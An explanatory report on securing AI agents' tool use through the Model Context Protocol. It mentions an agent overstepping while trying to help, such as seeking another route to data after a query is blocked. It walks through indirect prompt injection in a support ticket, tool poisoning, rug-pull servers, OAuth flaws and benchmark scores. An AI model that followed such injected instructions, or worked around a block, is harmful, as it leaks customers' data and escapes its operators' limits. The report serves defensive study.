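# Security controls proposed for AI agents' tool use, and the evidence that they work

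## How an agent calls tools, what can go wrong, and how defences are scored

An AI agent is a language model that an application has connected to tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email or run code. The model reads a user's request, selects a tool and writes a structured instruction for it, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This lets the model do office work, but it also means that a model with access to company systems reads a lot of text written by strangers.

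Engineers have proposed many ways to make agents' tool use safe, and the proposals overlap a good deal. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) grouped the recurring ideas into five kinds of control: authentication with narrow permissions, provenance tracking, sandboxing, policy enforcement on each call, and central governance of which tools people may use. To judge whether these controls work, readers need to know how a tool call travels, where an attacker can interfere with it, and what the scores in the research literature measure.

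Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools and data sources. In announcing the July 2026 revision, its maintainers said the main development kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One tool call from start to finish

For example, a company's support staff might hand customer tickets to an agent. The agent can read tickets, query the data warehouse (the central database of customers, orders and invoices) and send email. A separate MCP server provides each ability.

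In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application that the support worker sees, and it runs the conversation with the model and enforces permissions. For each server, the host creates one client, a connector that talks only to that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

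When the agent starts up, each client sends its server a message named `tools/list`. The server answers with a name for each tool, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments the tool takes. The host copies these descriptions into the model's context, the body of text that the model reads before it writes anything. A support worker now asks the agent to deal with a ticket about a missing parcel. The model reads the ticket, decides that it needs the status of the order, and proposes a call. It can do no more than propose, since a model only produces text. The client turns the proposal into a message to the warehouse server, which in shortened form looks like this:

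```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "query_warehouse",
            "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4471"}}}
```

The server runs the query with whatever database credentials it holds and returns the rows. The host adds the rows to the context and the model continues, perhaps with another query or a call to the email server to send the customer a reply.

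Text from outsiders reaches the model at two points in this loop, when the tool descriptions arrive and whenever a tool returns a result. After the model proposes a call and before the client sends it, ordinary code can inspect the call and stop it, and a person can stop it too. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the interface to the host's developer.

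A server can also add a tool while the agent is in use and notify the client. Errico and colleagues observe that almost all hosts then make the new tool available without asking anyone. Servers may attach hints to a tool, for example that it is read-only, but the specification requires clients to distrust these hints unless they trust the server.

Errico and colleagues wrote about the June 2025 revision of the protocol. The roles and basic messages have stayed the same since then, but the way clients connect to servers has changed. In the November 2025 revision, a client calling a tool over HTTP still had to open a session first and include its identifier in every later message. The maintainers' notes on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026), show the same call as one self-contained request that repeats the tool's name in an HTTP header. A gateway (a proxy between agents and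 servers) can therefore identify the tool without reading the message body.

### Where the server runs

MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages, and the choice affects what a bad server can reach. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the local transport, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess on its own machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Someone who installs a local MCP server for email from a public package site is therefore running a stranger's code on a work laptop, though many users would describe this as connecting their agent to an app. Errico and colleagues point out that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar applications ran such servers without a sandbox by default, so the code could open any file the user could open, read passwords and keys from environment variables, and use the network.

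Over HTTP, the server is an independent process at a web address, and many clients can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) allows the server to run on the user's own machine, where it should accept connections only from that machine, but it usually runs on a computer that somebody else operates. A remote server's code has no direct access to the laptop's files, but the company cannot inspect what the server does with the data it receives, and the operator can change the code at any time without sending anything to the user.

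### The hostile ticket

A support ticket begins as an ordinary complaint about a late delivery. Further down, it contains instructions for the support agent to export the customer table, supposedly to diagnose the fault, and email it to an address given in the ticket. This example is adapted from Errico and colleagues, whose ticket instructs the agent to zip the logs from every data warehouse it can reach and upload them to the attacker's website.

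The writer of the ticket has no account on the company's systems and doesn't need one. If the model treats the paragraph as part of its job, it queries the warehouse and sends the email itself, using well-formed calls and permissions the company meant it to have.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, named the underlying condition the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In a post on tool annotations, the MCP maintainers conclude that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Whether a tool that searches email is safe, for example, depends on what else the agent can do. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar invitation, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine.

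Removing any one of the three prevents this particular theft. Without the warehouse there is much less to steal, without an outward channel the agent can't send the customer table out, and without tickets from strangers nobody can plant the instruction. But the support agent needs all three to do its work. The trifecta also doesn't cover every kind of harm. A ticket that gets an agent to delete records does damage without an outward channel.

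The ticket is an *indirect prompt injection*, in which the agent follows instructions placed in data it reads. (In a direct injection, the attacker types to the model.) It works because language models operate directly on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). The injected text can also come from the server's own code. Errico and colleagues built a server with a feedback tool that returned a message thanking the agent for its report and then, citing the company's IT policy, requesting the contents of its configuration files. They write that several commercial agents complied, but they don't name the agents or give a success rate.

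In *tool poisoning*, an attacker puts hostile instructions in a tool's name, description or schema. Errico and colleagues give the example of a description with an instruction to "verify permissions" by reading a file of cloud credentials and sending it to a diagnostic tool. The host loads descriptions at the start, so the text can take effect even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Many hosts do not show users the descriptions by default.

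In a *post-approval change*, often called a rug pull, a server becomes malicious after people have come to trust it. In September 2025 someone altered an unofficial server for the email service Postmark so that it sent a blind copy of every message to an outside address. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week. The attack did not depend on fooling a model, because the server's code added the copy when the agent sent an ordinary email.

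A *confused deputy*, an older computer security term, is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The support agent becomes one when it obeys the ticket. The warehouse accepts the query because the agent is allowed to make it, without checking on whose behalf the agent is acting, so a valid login gives less protection than it seems to.

### Three adversaries and five controls

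Errico and colleagues sort the threats by who causes them. Content injectors have no access to the agent or its settings, but they can write tickets, emails, calendar entries or pull requests that the agent will read. Suppliers of servers can do more. They can publish a malicious server, poison its descriptions or alter one that people already use, and a local server runs their code on the victim's machine. The last adversary is the agent itself when it oversteps while trying to help. It might paste a customer's card details into a reply because they seemed relevant, or look for another way to get data after a query is blocked. Defences that look for intruders struggle with this case because there is no attacker, every call is valid and the software has no bug.

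Against these they set the five categories of control.

- Authentication and authorisation tie each call to a particular user and limit it to what that user's role permits.
- Provenance tracking records who asked for what, which tools the agent called with which arguments, and what came back.
- Isolation and sandboxing confine each server to a container or virtual machine with restricted files, network access and computing resources.
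- Inline policy enforcement inspects traffic between agent and server as it passes, and redacts, blocks or reports whatever breaks a rule.
- Central governance lets security staff decide which servers and tools anyone in the organisation can use, and which versions of them.

These categories overlap. Filtering tool responses is listed under sandboxing and scanning for personal data under policy enforcement, though one piece of software might well do both. Errico and colleagues match controls to attacks in a table, but they do not claim that any single control fully stops any threat. They rely on the layers together and do not measure how well the layers work.

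Errico works at Vanta, Ngiam at MintMCP and Sojan at Darktrace. MintMCP sells an MCP gateway, and the three propose to enforce all five controls through a gateway. Their account of the attacks is credible whether or not that recommendation is sound, since the attacks are easy to describe and some have happened. The recommendation needs evidence from people with less commercial interest in it.

### Four measures, on ten imaginary runs

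Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give an agent a set of tasks and plant attacks in some of the runs. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Benign utility* is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and *utility under attack* is the share it completes when there is one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that a control blocks or flags.

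Suppose the company tests its agent on ten tickets, running each once in a clean copy and once with the hostile paragraph added. The ten clean runs require 40 tool calls, all harmless. Control A refuses every tool call. Control B lets the agent email only the customer who opened the ticket. The results below are invented.

| | No control | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
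| Benign utility | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Utility under attack | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 100% | 5% (2 of 40 calls) |

Control A has the better attack-success score, but it stops the agent from doing any work. Almost anyone would choose control B, although it lets one attack through and fails one legitimate ticket. The attack succeeds because the thief asked for the table to be sent to his own registered address, and the legitimate ticket fails because it needed an email to a courier. Control B's false-positive rate is only 5%, yet it lost one of the nine tickets the agent could otherwise have handled, because a task is a chain of calls and one wrong refusal can make the whole task fail.

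Ten runs would also be far too few to show that a defence works. If attacks succeed at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in ten independent runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 0.26. Seeing no successes in ten runs is therefore compatible with an attack that works one time in four.

Real experiments have produced milder versions of control A. When Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a detector of injected text in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o, attack success fell from 57.7% to 8.0%, but benign utility also fell, from 83.0% to 41.5%. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a standard attack to 0.0%, while clean utility dropped from 89.5% to 54.4%. An agent can also have a misleadingly low attack success rate with no control in place. In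 *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but the researchers saw in the logs that it often put off financial actions when the request was vague. They had to instruct it to act without asking for clarification before they could learn much about its resistance to attacks.

Utility under attack also needs care because researchers define it differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent finishes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* (2026) requires only that the user's task succeed, so an agent that answers the customer and also mails out the customer table counts towards both utility and attack success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues appear to use the looser definition, because their figures for undefended GPT-4o, 50.0% utility under attack and 57.7% attack success, add up to more than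 100%.

### AgentDojo

Several of these numbers come from AgentDojo, the test environment used in most studies. Debenedetti and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, released it in 2024. It simulates four workplaces with working tools and data that change as the agent acts, so an email the agent sends appears in the simulated outbox. Each workplace has a set of user tasks ("Can you please pay the bill…") and a set of attacker's goals ("Send as much money as possible to…"). Every pairing of a task and a goal from the same workplace is one security test.

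| Workplace | User tasks (2024) | Attacker's goals (2024) | Pairs (2024) | Pairs (version 1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All of AgentDojo's growth is in its office suite. Some of it came from *agentdojo inspect*, a version listed in the US government's data catalogue. The AgentDojo project later adopted that version's tasks on mass data theft.

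The hostile text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or a file. After each run, fixed code compares the state of the workplace before and after to check, for example, whether money moved or a message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the environment also checks whether an agent can carry out the attacker's goal when asked openly, which helps to distinguish an agent that resists the attack from one that is incapable of carrying it out.

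AgentDojo's weak point is the attacks that people run on it. Its designers intended others to add attacks adapted to each defence, but many studies reuse a stock message that tells the agent to perform the attacker's task before the user's. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all five benchmarks it examined relied on such templates. The stock message is now largely ineffective against newer models. It succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Attacks generated by AutoDojo succeeded in 8.2% of cases even with PIGuard on, a higher rate than the stock message achieved against the undefended model. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero with a simple filter, and took this partly as a sign that the benchmark had become too easy.

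How often attacks succeed also depends on how much the user's request leaves open, and "Deal with this ticket" leaves almost everything open. In the banking suite, AutoDojo's attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

Two papers that both report an attack success rate on AgentDojo may therefore have measured different things. *Render Before Reading* tried seven templates on each of 130 pairs and counted the attack on a pair as successful if any template worked, a much harsher test than a single attempt. AgentDojo always places the hostile text in data that a tool returns, as in the ticket attack. A good score therefore doesn't show how a defence would handle a poisoned tool description, or a server like the Postmark one that changes after people trust it.

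## Authentication scoped to the user and the task

The warehouse server in the example runs each query with its own database credentials. Suppose these are a single key that an administrator put in a configuration file last year and that every support worker's agent now uses. The key is poor for authentication, which means establishing who is calling, because it proves only that the caller has the key. It is also poor for authorisation, which means deciding what that caller may do, because it must carry enough rights for whichever worker needs the most.

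If thirty workers' agents share one database key and a hostile ticket gets one of them to export the customer table, the database log will show the key's name and the time, but not whose agent did it. If a laptop is stolen, the company must replace the key on every machine, and until it does, the thief has the same access as everyone else. With a separate token for each worker, the log would identify the worker, and an administrator could cancel one token without affecting the others.

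MCP handles this with OAuth, a family of standards that lets people give an application limited access to an account without giving it their password. OAuth has four parties. In the example, the support worker is the resource owner, the person the agent acts for. The agent's MCP client is the OAuth client, and the warehouse server is the resource server. A separate authorisation server, often the company's existing login system, issues the tokens.

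*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the agent to a fiduciary, who holds someone else's authority for a narrow purpose. An ordinary web application mostly acts when its user clicks, so the user and the application feel like one actor. But an agent may make hundreds of calls after a single approval, and the user will not have foreseen most of them. Dissanayaka works at WSO2, which sells identity software.

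### From a first request to a valid token

In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the text of the July 2026 revision, the flow begins with a failure. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it with a response like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="<address of a metadata document>",
                         scope="orders:read"
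```

The client fetches the metadata document, which lists the authorisation servers that the warehouse server trusts. It then fetches the authorisation server's metadata to find out where to log the user in and where to request tokens. This discovery step means nobody has to guess where the user should log in, and an attacker can't trick the agent into using a fake login service.

Discovery adds a risk because the client fetches addresses supplied by an unknown server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a malicious server that supplies the internal address where cloud machines collect their credentials. A client running in a company's cloud would request that address from inside the network. The guidance recommends that such clients refuse to fetch addresses in private ranges.

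The client must next be registered with the authorisation server, which needs an identifier for the client and a list of its redirect addresses, the places where the browser may deliver the result of a login. A strict check against this list stops an attacker from substituting their own address. If the client and server have an existing relationship, an administrator can register the client in advance. Otherwise the specification recommends a Client ID Metadata Document, in which the client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and redirect addresses. An older mechanism, dynamic client registration, lets any program post its details to an open endpoint and receive an identifier.

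The client now opens the user's browser for consent. The user logs in at the authorisation server, so the agent never handles the password. The user then approves or rejects the scopes on the page. This prevents a client from granting itself access, if the page makes clear who is asking and where the response will go. The client also sends a random value called `state` and discards any response that lacks it. Otherwise an attacker could insert their own login response into the user's session.

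After the user approves, the browser returns to the client with a short-lived authorisation code. A client that uses several authorisation servers can be vulnerable to a mix-up attack, in which a malicious server obtains a code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, the client records the issuer it expects before opening the browser and compares it with the issuer in the response. The protection is incomplete because the specification only recommends that authorisation servers include their identity. If a server neither advertises this feature nor uses it, the client proceeds without the check.

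The code is still worth stealing, and the defence against theft is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Before the login, the client generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier)).

In Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), the client generates a random secret, called the verifier, and sends a hash of it, called the challenge, with the login request. When the client later exchanges the authorisation code for a token, it includes the verifier, and the authorisation server checks that the verifier's hash matches the challenge. Someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it, because they don't have the verifier and can't work it out from the hash. Desktop clients depend on this because a program on a user's machine can't reliably keep a permanent secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients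 to stop if the authorisation server's metadata does not list PKCE support.

The client includes the warehouse server's address as the `resource` parameter in both the login request and the token request. An authorisation server that supports the parameter issues a token with the warehouse server as its audience, so the token shouldn't work anywhere else. The token should also expire soon, to limit the damage if it leaks.

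The client attaches the token to every request. In the last step, the audience check, the warehouse server must reject any token that the authorisation server issued for a different service. Without this check, a malicious email server that receives a worker's email token could use it to read the orders on the warehouse server.

A token can also be valid but too narrow. If the agent holds `orders:read` and tries to change an order, the warehouse server should return a 403 error that names the missing scope. The client then requests a wider token, a process the specification calls step-up authorisation. It requests the new scope along with all those it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. As a result, a long-running agent tends to accumulate permissions. Tokens can also start out broad. If the server's first refusal includes no scope, the client requests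 every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal, but whether it is depends on the developer.

All this applies to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server takes its credentials from its environment instead, so whether each worker has separate credentials depends on how the company distributes them, for example through a central gateway.

### Why a server must not forward a token

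To answer a question about a parcel, the warehouse server may need to call the courier's API. One shortcut is to forward the token that came with the agent's request. This works only if the warehouse or the courier fails to check the token's audience, since each should reject tokens issued for the other.

The Model Context Protocol forbids the practice and lists its risks. Clients with tokens that work directly at the courier's API can bypass any rate limits or request checks in the warehouse server. The warehouse server may be unable to read the token, and then it can't tell its clients apart. The courier's log may attribute the requests to someone other than the server that sent them, a problem shared keys also cause. An attacker who breaks into one service in the chain can use the token at the others. The warehouse server should instead obtain its own token from the courier's authorisation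 server.

Doing so can create a more traditional kind of confused deputy than the support agent. Suppose the warehouse server uses one fixed client identifier at the courier for all its users. A worker approves the connection once, and the courier's login page sets a cookie to remember the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the warehouse server, using their own redirect address, and sends the worker a link. When the worker clicks it, the courier's page recognises the fixed identifier, finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The courier's authorization code goes to the warehouse server, which issues its own code and sends it to the attacker. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can act as the worker.

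To prevent this, the warehouse server must show a consent page for each new client before contacting the courier. The attack does not involve a language model, and the consent page does not protect against hostile tickets.

### From no rules to the July 2026 revision

MCP acquired these rules in less than two years.

| Revision | Main additions on authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; remote servers could operate without authentication |
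| March 2025 | An OAuth 2.1 framework for servers on HTTP |
| June 2025 | A separate authorisation server, discovery through the MCP server's metadata, and tokens for a single audience |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents, wider discovery, and requests for extra scopes during use |
| July 2026 | An issuer check by clients, separate credentials for each authorisation server, and the deprecation of dynamic registration |

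The protocol began mainly as a way to connect programs on one machine, which helps explain the empty first row. In March 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) listed the OAuth framework as the first major change. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional, although *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as mandatory for HTTP. Authorisation is still optional in the July 2026 revision, so a developer can leave it out and still conform to the protocol.

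Parecki (2025), a co-author of one of the OAuth standards that MCP adopted, noted that the June revision no longer required MCP servers to log users in or issue tokens. A company could leave that work to a dedicated login system, so the developer of a small warehouse server had less to get wrong. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the same revision required clients to include the `resource` parameter to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

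The November changes covered clients and servers with no prior relationship. Model Context Protocol (2025) made Client ID Metadata Documents a recommended way to register, and added the 403 response a server sends when a client needs another scope. Dissanayaka warns that the metadata documents only let the authorisation server look up who a client claims to be. The server must still decide whether to trust the client, because an attacker can publish a metadata document too.

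By July 2026 most of the work consisted of fixing the existing authorisation design. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to store their credentials separately for each authorisation server and to register again if a service moves to a new one. Dynamic registration is now deprecated, but the deprecation policy requires at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed, so it will remain in the specification until July 2027 or later. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. MCP is unusual in connecting so many parties with no prior relationship, since one client may deal with many servers, each with its own authorisation server.

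### What researchers found on live servers

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, measured how closely real servers follow these rules. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate endpoints. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found that one was not a real MCP server.

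Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The open servers are probably less of a risk than their number suggests, because most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

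The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw. They used the coding assistant VS Code Copilot as the MCP client, while software recorded its traffic and altered selected requests. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. All 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 (95.8%) |
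| Login works without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 (68.1%) |
| Consent page does not show the redirect address | 72 (60.5%) |
| Login accepts an altered redirect address | 28 (23.5%) |
| Login accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Server requires PKCE from its clients but omits it when calling other services | 12 (10.1%) |
| Server trusts routing data that an attacker can alter | 7 (5.9%) |
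| Authorisation code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) |
| `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 (2.5%) |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the published total, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Their selection of the 119 servers matters more. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, they kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because they would have had to register with each of the others by hand. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to require no authentication, and 7 that returned a result without any action by the user. They could not test another 573, because 316 were behind strict enterprise access controls, 207 had connection or execution failures, and 50 did not offer dynamic registration after all.

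The researchers therefore studied only servers with the feature that produces the most common flaw. Of these, 114 let anyone register, which is not very surprising because the feature is designed to let strangers register. The result can't be extended to the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise dynamic registration, and it may be too pessimistic for the 316 behind enterprise controls, whose owners had evidently considered security. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, where a company would normally keep a data warehouse.

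Selection doesn't explain everything, though. At least 102 of the 119 (85.7%) had a fault in PKCE or on the consent page, neither of which results from offering dynamic registration. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers lacked a defence against at least one known threat. Developers often get OAuth wrong, and there is little reason to expect those who write MCP servers to do better.

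The attacks need a victim's help. In the most common case, the attacker registers a client with their own redirect address and sends someone a login link. If the victim clicks and approves, the authorisation server sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because it ensures that whoever began the flow also finishes it, and the attacker began it. The remaining safeguard is the consent page, which on 72 servers didn't show where the code would go.

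Other flaws become serious in combination. On one server that lets AI tools edit a team's documents and projects, an attacker could take over an account by both changing the redirect address and stripping PKCE from the request. The researchers confirmed the faults using only their own accounts, reported them to the vendors and received nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

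The July revision came after the study. Its deprecation of dynamic registration is aimed at the most common of the study's nine flaws, and its new issuer check addresses the mix-up attack, which is not among the nine. A server can also undermine a correct login afterwards. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation for later calls regardless of who is calling, so different callers in effect share a key again.

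### Tokens for one task and one sender

Even correctly implemented OAuth usually issues a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Engineers can restrict the token by making it expire quickly, limiting it to one task or binding it to its sender. With sender binding, the client signs each request with a private key, and the server checks the signature against a public key recorded in the token. A thief who copies the token but not the private key can't use it.

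*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, combines all three limits and adds a check on the server's software. It addresses changes made after authorisation. The agent may have a token for the warehouse server, but the operator may since have reverted to a vulnerable version or begun routing requests through an undeclared proxy. The design replaces one broad permission with a *lease* for each risky call. For a query about order 4471, it would work as follows.

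1. The host writes down the limits of the call. They cover the tool, the operation, the order, the permitted arguments and any other services that may take part.
2. A verifier examines evidence about the software that will handle the call, and signs a result with an expiry time.
3. A lease issuer combines the OAuth permission, the sender's key, the limits and the verifier's result into a short-lived lease.
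4. A gate in front of the warehouse tool checks the token, the lease, the sender's signature and the age of the verifier's result. It then compares the call with the limits, and only after that does the query run.

Ding and colleagues state the rule as a logical condition:

Allow ⇒ OAuthOK ∧ FreshWorkload ∧ WithinBounds

The gate may admit a call only if the OAuth permission is valid, the software passed a recent check, and the call stays within its limits.

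To test the design, they wrote six kinds of attack that misused an agent's authority, such as calling the wrong tool or reusing a permission at a later step, and four kinds of harmless task. They ran each ten times. A server that checked only for a valid token blocked none of the attacks. Short-lived permissions with limits on each request, but no check on the software, blocked four of the six kinds. A system that checked the tool, the arguments and the order of steps, but had no sender binding or software check, blocked five. The full design blocked all six, and no version refused a harmless task. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from limiting what each call could do, which is much easier to build than the rest. The baseline was weak, since a server with well-chosen scopes would have refused some of the calls.

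In a separate test, Ding and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time and ran 190 attacks against what was left.

| Part removed | Attacks blocked | Attacks that succeeded again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None |
| Sender binding | 89.47% | Replayed tokens; leases copied to another client |
| Freshness check | 89.47% | Software swapped after the check; old results reused |
| Limits on other services | 84.21% | Undeclared proxies; requests to internal cloud addresses |
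| Software check | 84.21% | Compromised or substituted software |
| Receipts | 78.95% | Missing or forged records of the call |

The table is good evidence that each part does a distinct job, but it doesn't show which part matters most. The 190 attacks are 19 scenarios run ten times each, and removing any one part let through 20, 30 or 40 attacks. Removing sender binding let through 20, or 10.53% of the total, because two of the 19 scenarios involved a stolen token or lease. If the researchers had written four such scenarios, sender binding would have looked about twice as important.

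The design also depends heavily on how recent the software check is. When the gate accepted results up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attempt to swap the software between the check and the call. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of them, and at five seconds none. Checking the software once, when the client connects, would offer little protection against this attack.

Ding and colleagues report that the full design raised the 95th-percentile response time for normal requests from 12.20 to 15.34 milliseconds, a 25.7% increase. With 40 requests in each condition, that percentile depends on the slowest two or three. One of the simpler versions took 17.30 milliseconds, longer than the full design, so much of the difference may be noise. The test ran on local machines with a simulated verifier and stored results. It suggests that the gate itself adds little delay, but doesn't show how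 much delay checking real hardware over a network would add.

Ding and colleagues call the system a prototype and exclude prompt injection from the threats it addresses. They also assume the gate can be trusted, although the server's provider normally controls it. The design can catch an intruder who replaces the provider's software, but a provider that turns malicious can remove the gate.

### The hostile ticket meets a narrow token

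Suppose the support company gives the agent a token for each ticket that lasts ten minutes, permits only reading, and covers only the customer who opened the ticket. If the hostile paragraph leads the agent to request the whole customer table, the warehouse server rejects the request. If the attacker opened the ticket under their own name, the agent can read only the attacker's own orders. This is a large improvement on the shared key, and it doesn't require the model to recognise the attack.

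Ordinary code has to set the limit. It can take the customer's number from the account that opened the ticket before the model reads any of the text. If the model chooses the customer after reading, the attacker can influence the choice. ACLE-MCP likewise relies on the host to write the correct limits into the lease.

Step-up authorisation can also undo the restriction. When the misled agent asks for the table, the server refuses and names the missing scope, which the client is then supposed to request. The support worker sees a consent page and may approve it, being busy and having asked the agent to deal with this ticket. Dissanayaka thinks something outside OAuth has to check what the user wanted at this point. OAuth can establish that a grant is valid, but "it does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." An agent that works through the queue overnight in its own name has no user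 to ask, and the specification lets its client either attempt the step-up or give up.

Some thefts are possible even when the agent's token is narrowly scoped. An attacker might send a genuine customer a message with hidden instructions, which the customer then forwards to support. The agent follows them, looking up that customer's address and orders, as its token permits, and emailing them to the attacker. Both servers receive valid tokens with the right audience and scope, and both logs correctly identify the support worker the agent acted for. A scope such as `email:send` typically doesn't restrict who receives the message, so preventing this theft requires a rule limiting which addresses the agent can email.

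## Provenance tracking by action records and data labels

When a forwarded message tricks the agent into emailing out a customer's address, the logs record the right support worker but don't show that the decision to send the email and the choice of recipient came from a stranger's text. Engineers use provenance tracking to preserve this history. The term covers two mechanisms, action records and data labels, which do quite different jobs.

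An action record is a log entry that links a tool call to a user, a time, its inputs and its outputs, and investigators read it after the event. A data label is a mark that stays with a value and shows where the value came from and who may receive it. Software reads the label before a call goes out and can stop the call. A company that has only action records can use them to trace how customer data leaked, but not to prevent the leak.

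Errico and colleagues use "provenance" mostly to mean records. The provenance column in their table of threats and controls consists largely of things to log, such as injection attempts, queries and tool responses. They treat tracing an agent's actions across several systems as an open research problem.

### What an action record contains

Errico and colleagues want every agent action to leave a structured entry with the user's identity, the exact time and a session identifier. The entry should also contain the user's original prompt, any reasoning the agent makes available, the names of the tool and its server, the arguments, the full response, and a list of the databases, files and APIs the agent touched. Personal details and passwords should appear only in redacted form, with a note of their type, their location and how the software found them. A shortened entry for the stolen address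 might look like this:

```json
{"user": "support-worker-17", "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:11Z", "session": "381",
 "prompt": "Deal with ticket 812",
 "server": "email", "tool": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "[email address]", "body": "[postal address]"},
 "response": "sent",
 "sources": ["ticket 812", "warehouse: customers"]}
```

Each entry in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also records the verdict of any policy that checked the call, the identity of anyone who approved it and the prompt that person saw, the software versions involved, and, if one agent passed work to another, the agent that made the request. Errico and colleagues want to keep the model's reasoning, but *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves it out because reasoning text varies between models and versions and can contain private material, and because the model's provider may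 forbid customers to log it.

A log is much easier to search when it stores information in separate fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. When they looked up particular policy verdicts, a structured query returned only relevant entries, while 1.3% of the hits from a plain text search were relevant. When they looked up which agent had delegated a task, 7.7% of the text search hits were relevant.

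### A chain of three entries

An intruder who can reach the company's systems may be able to reach its logs too. Errico and colleagues therefore ask for hash-chained logs. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short value, and in practice any change to the text changes the value. In a hash chain, each new value covers both the new entry and the value before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

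Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the log of the theft would be:

```
e1: agent reads ticket 812                   h1 = H(h0 || e1)
e2: agent looks up the customer's address    h2 = H(h1 || e2)
e3: agent emails the address to an outsider  h3 = H(h2 || e3)
```

| Change to the log | What someone checking it finds |
|---|---|
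| Alter e₂ to name another customer | The recomputed h₂ does not match the stored one |
| Delete e₂ and h₂ | e₃ now follows h₁, and the two together do not produce h₃ |
| Swap e₂ and e₃ | The hashes stop matching at the second entry |
| Alter e₂, then recompute h₂ and h₃ | Every hash matches |
| Delete e₃ and h₃ | Every remaining hash matches |

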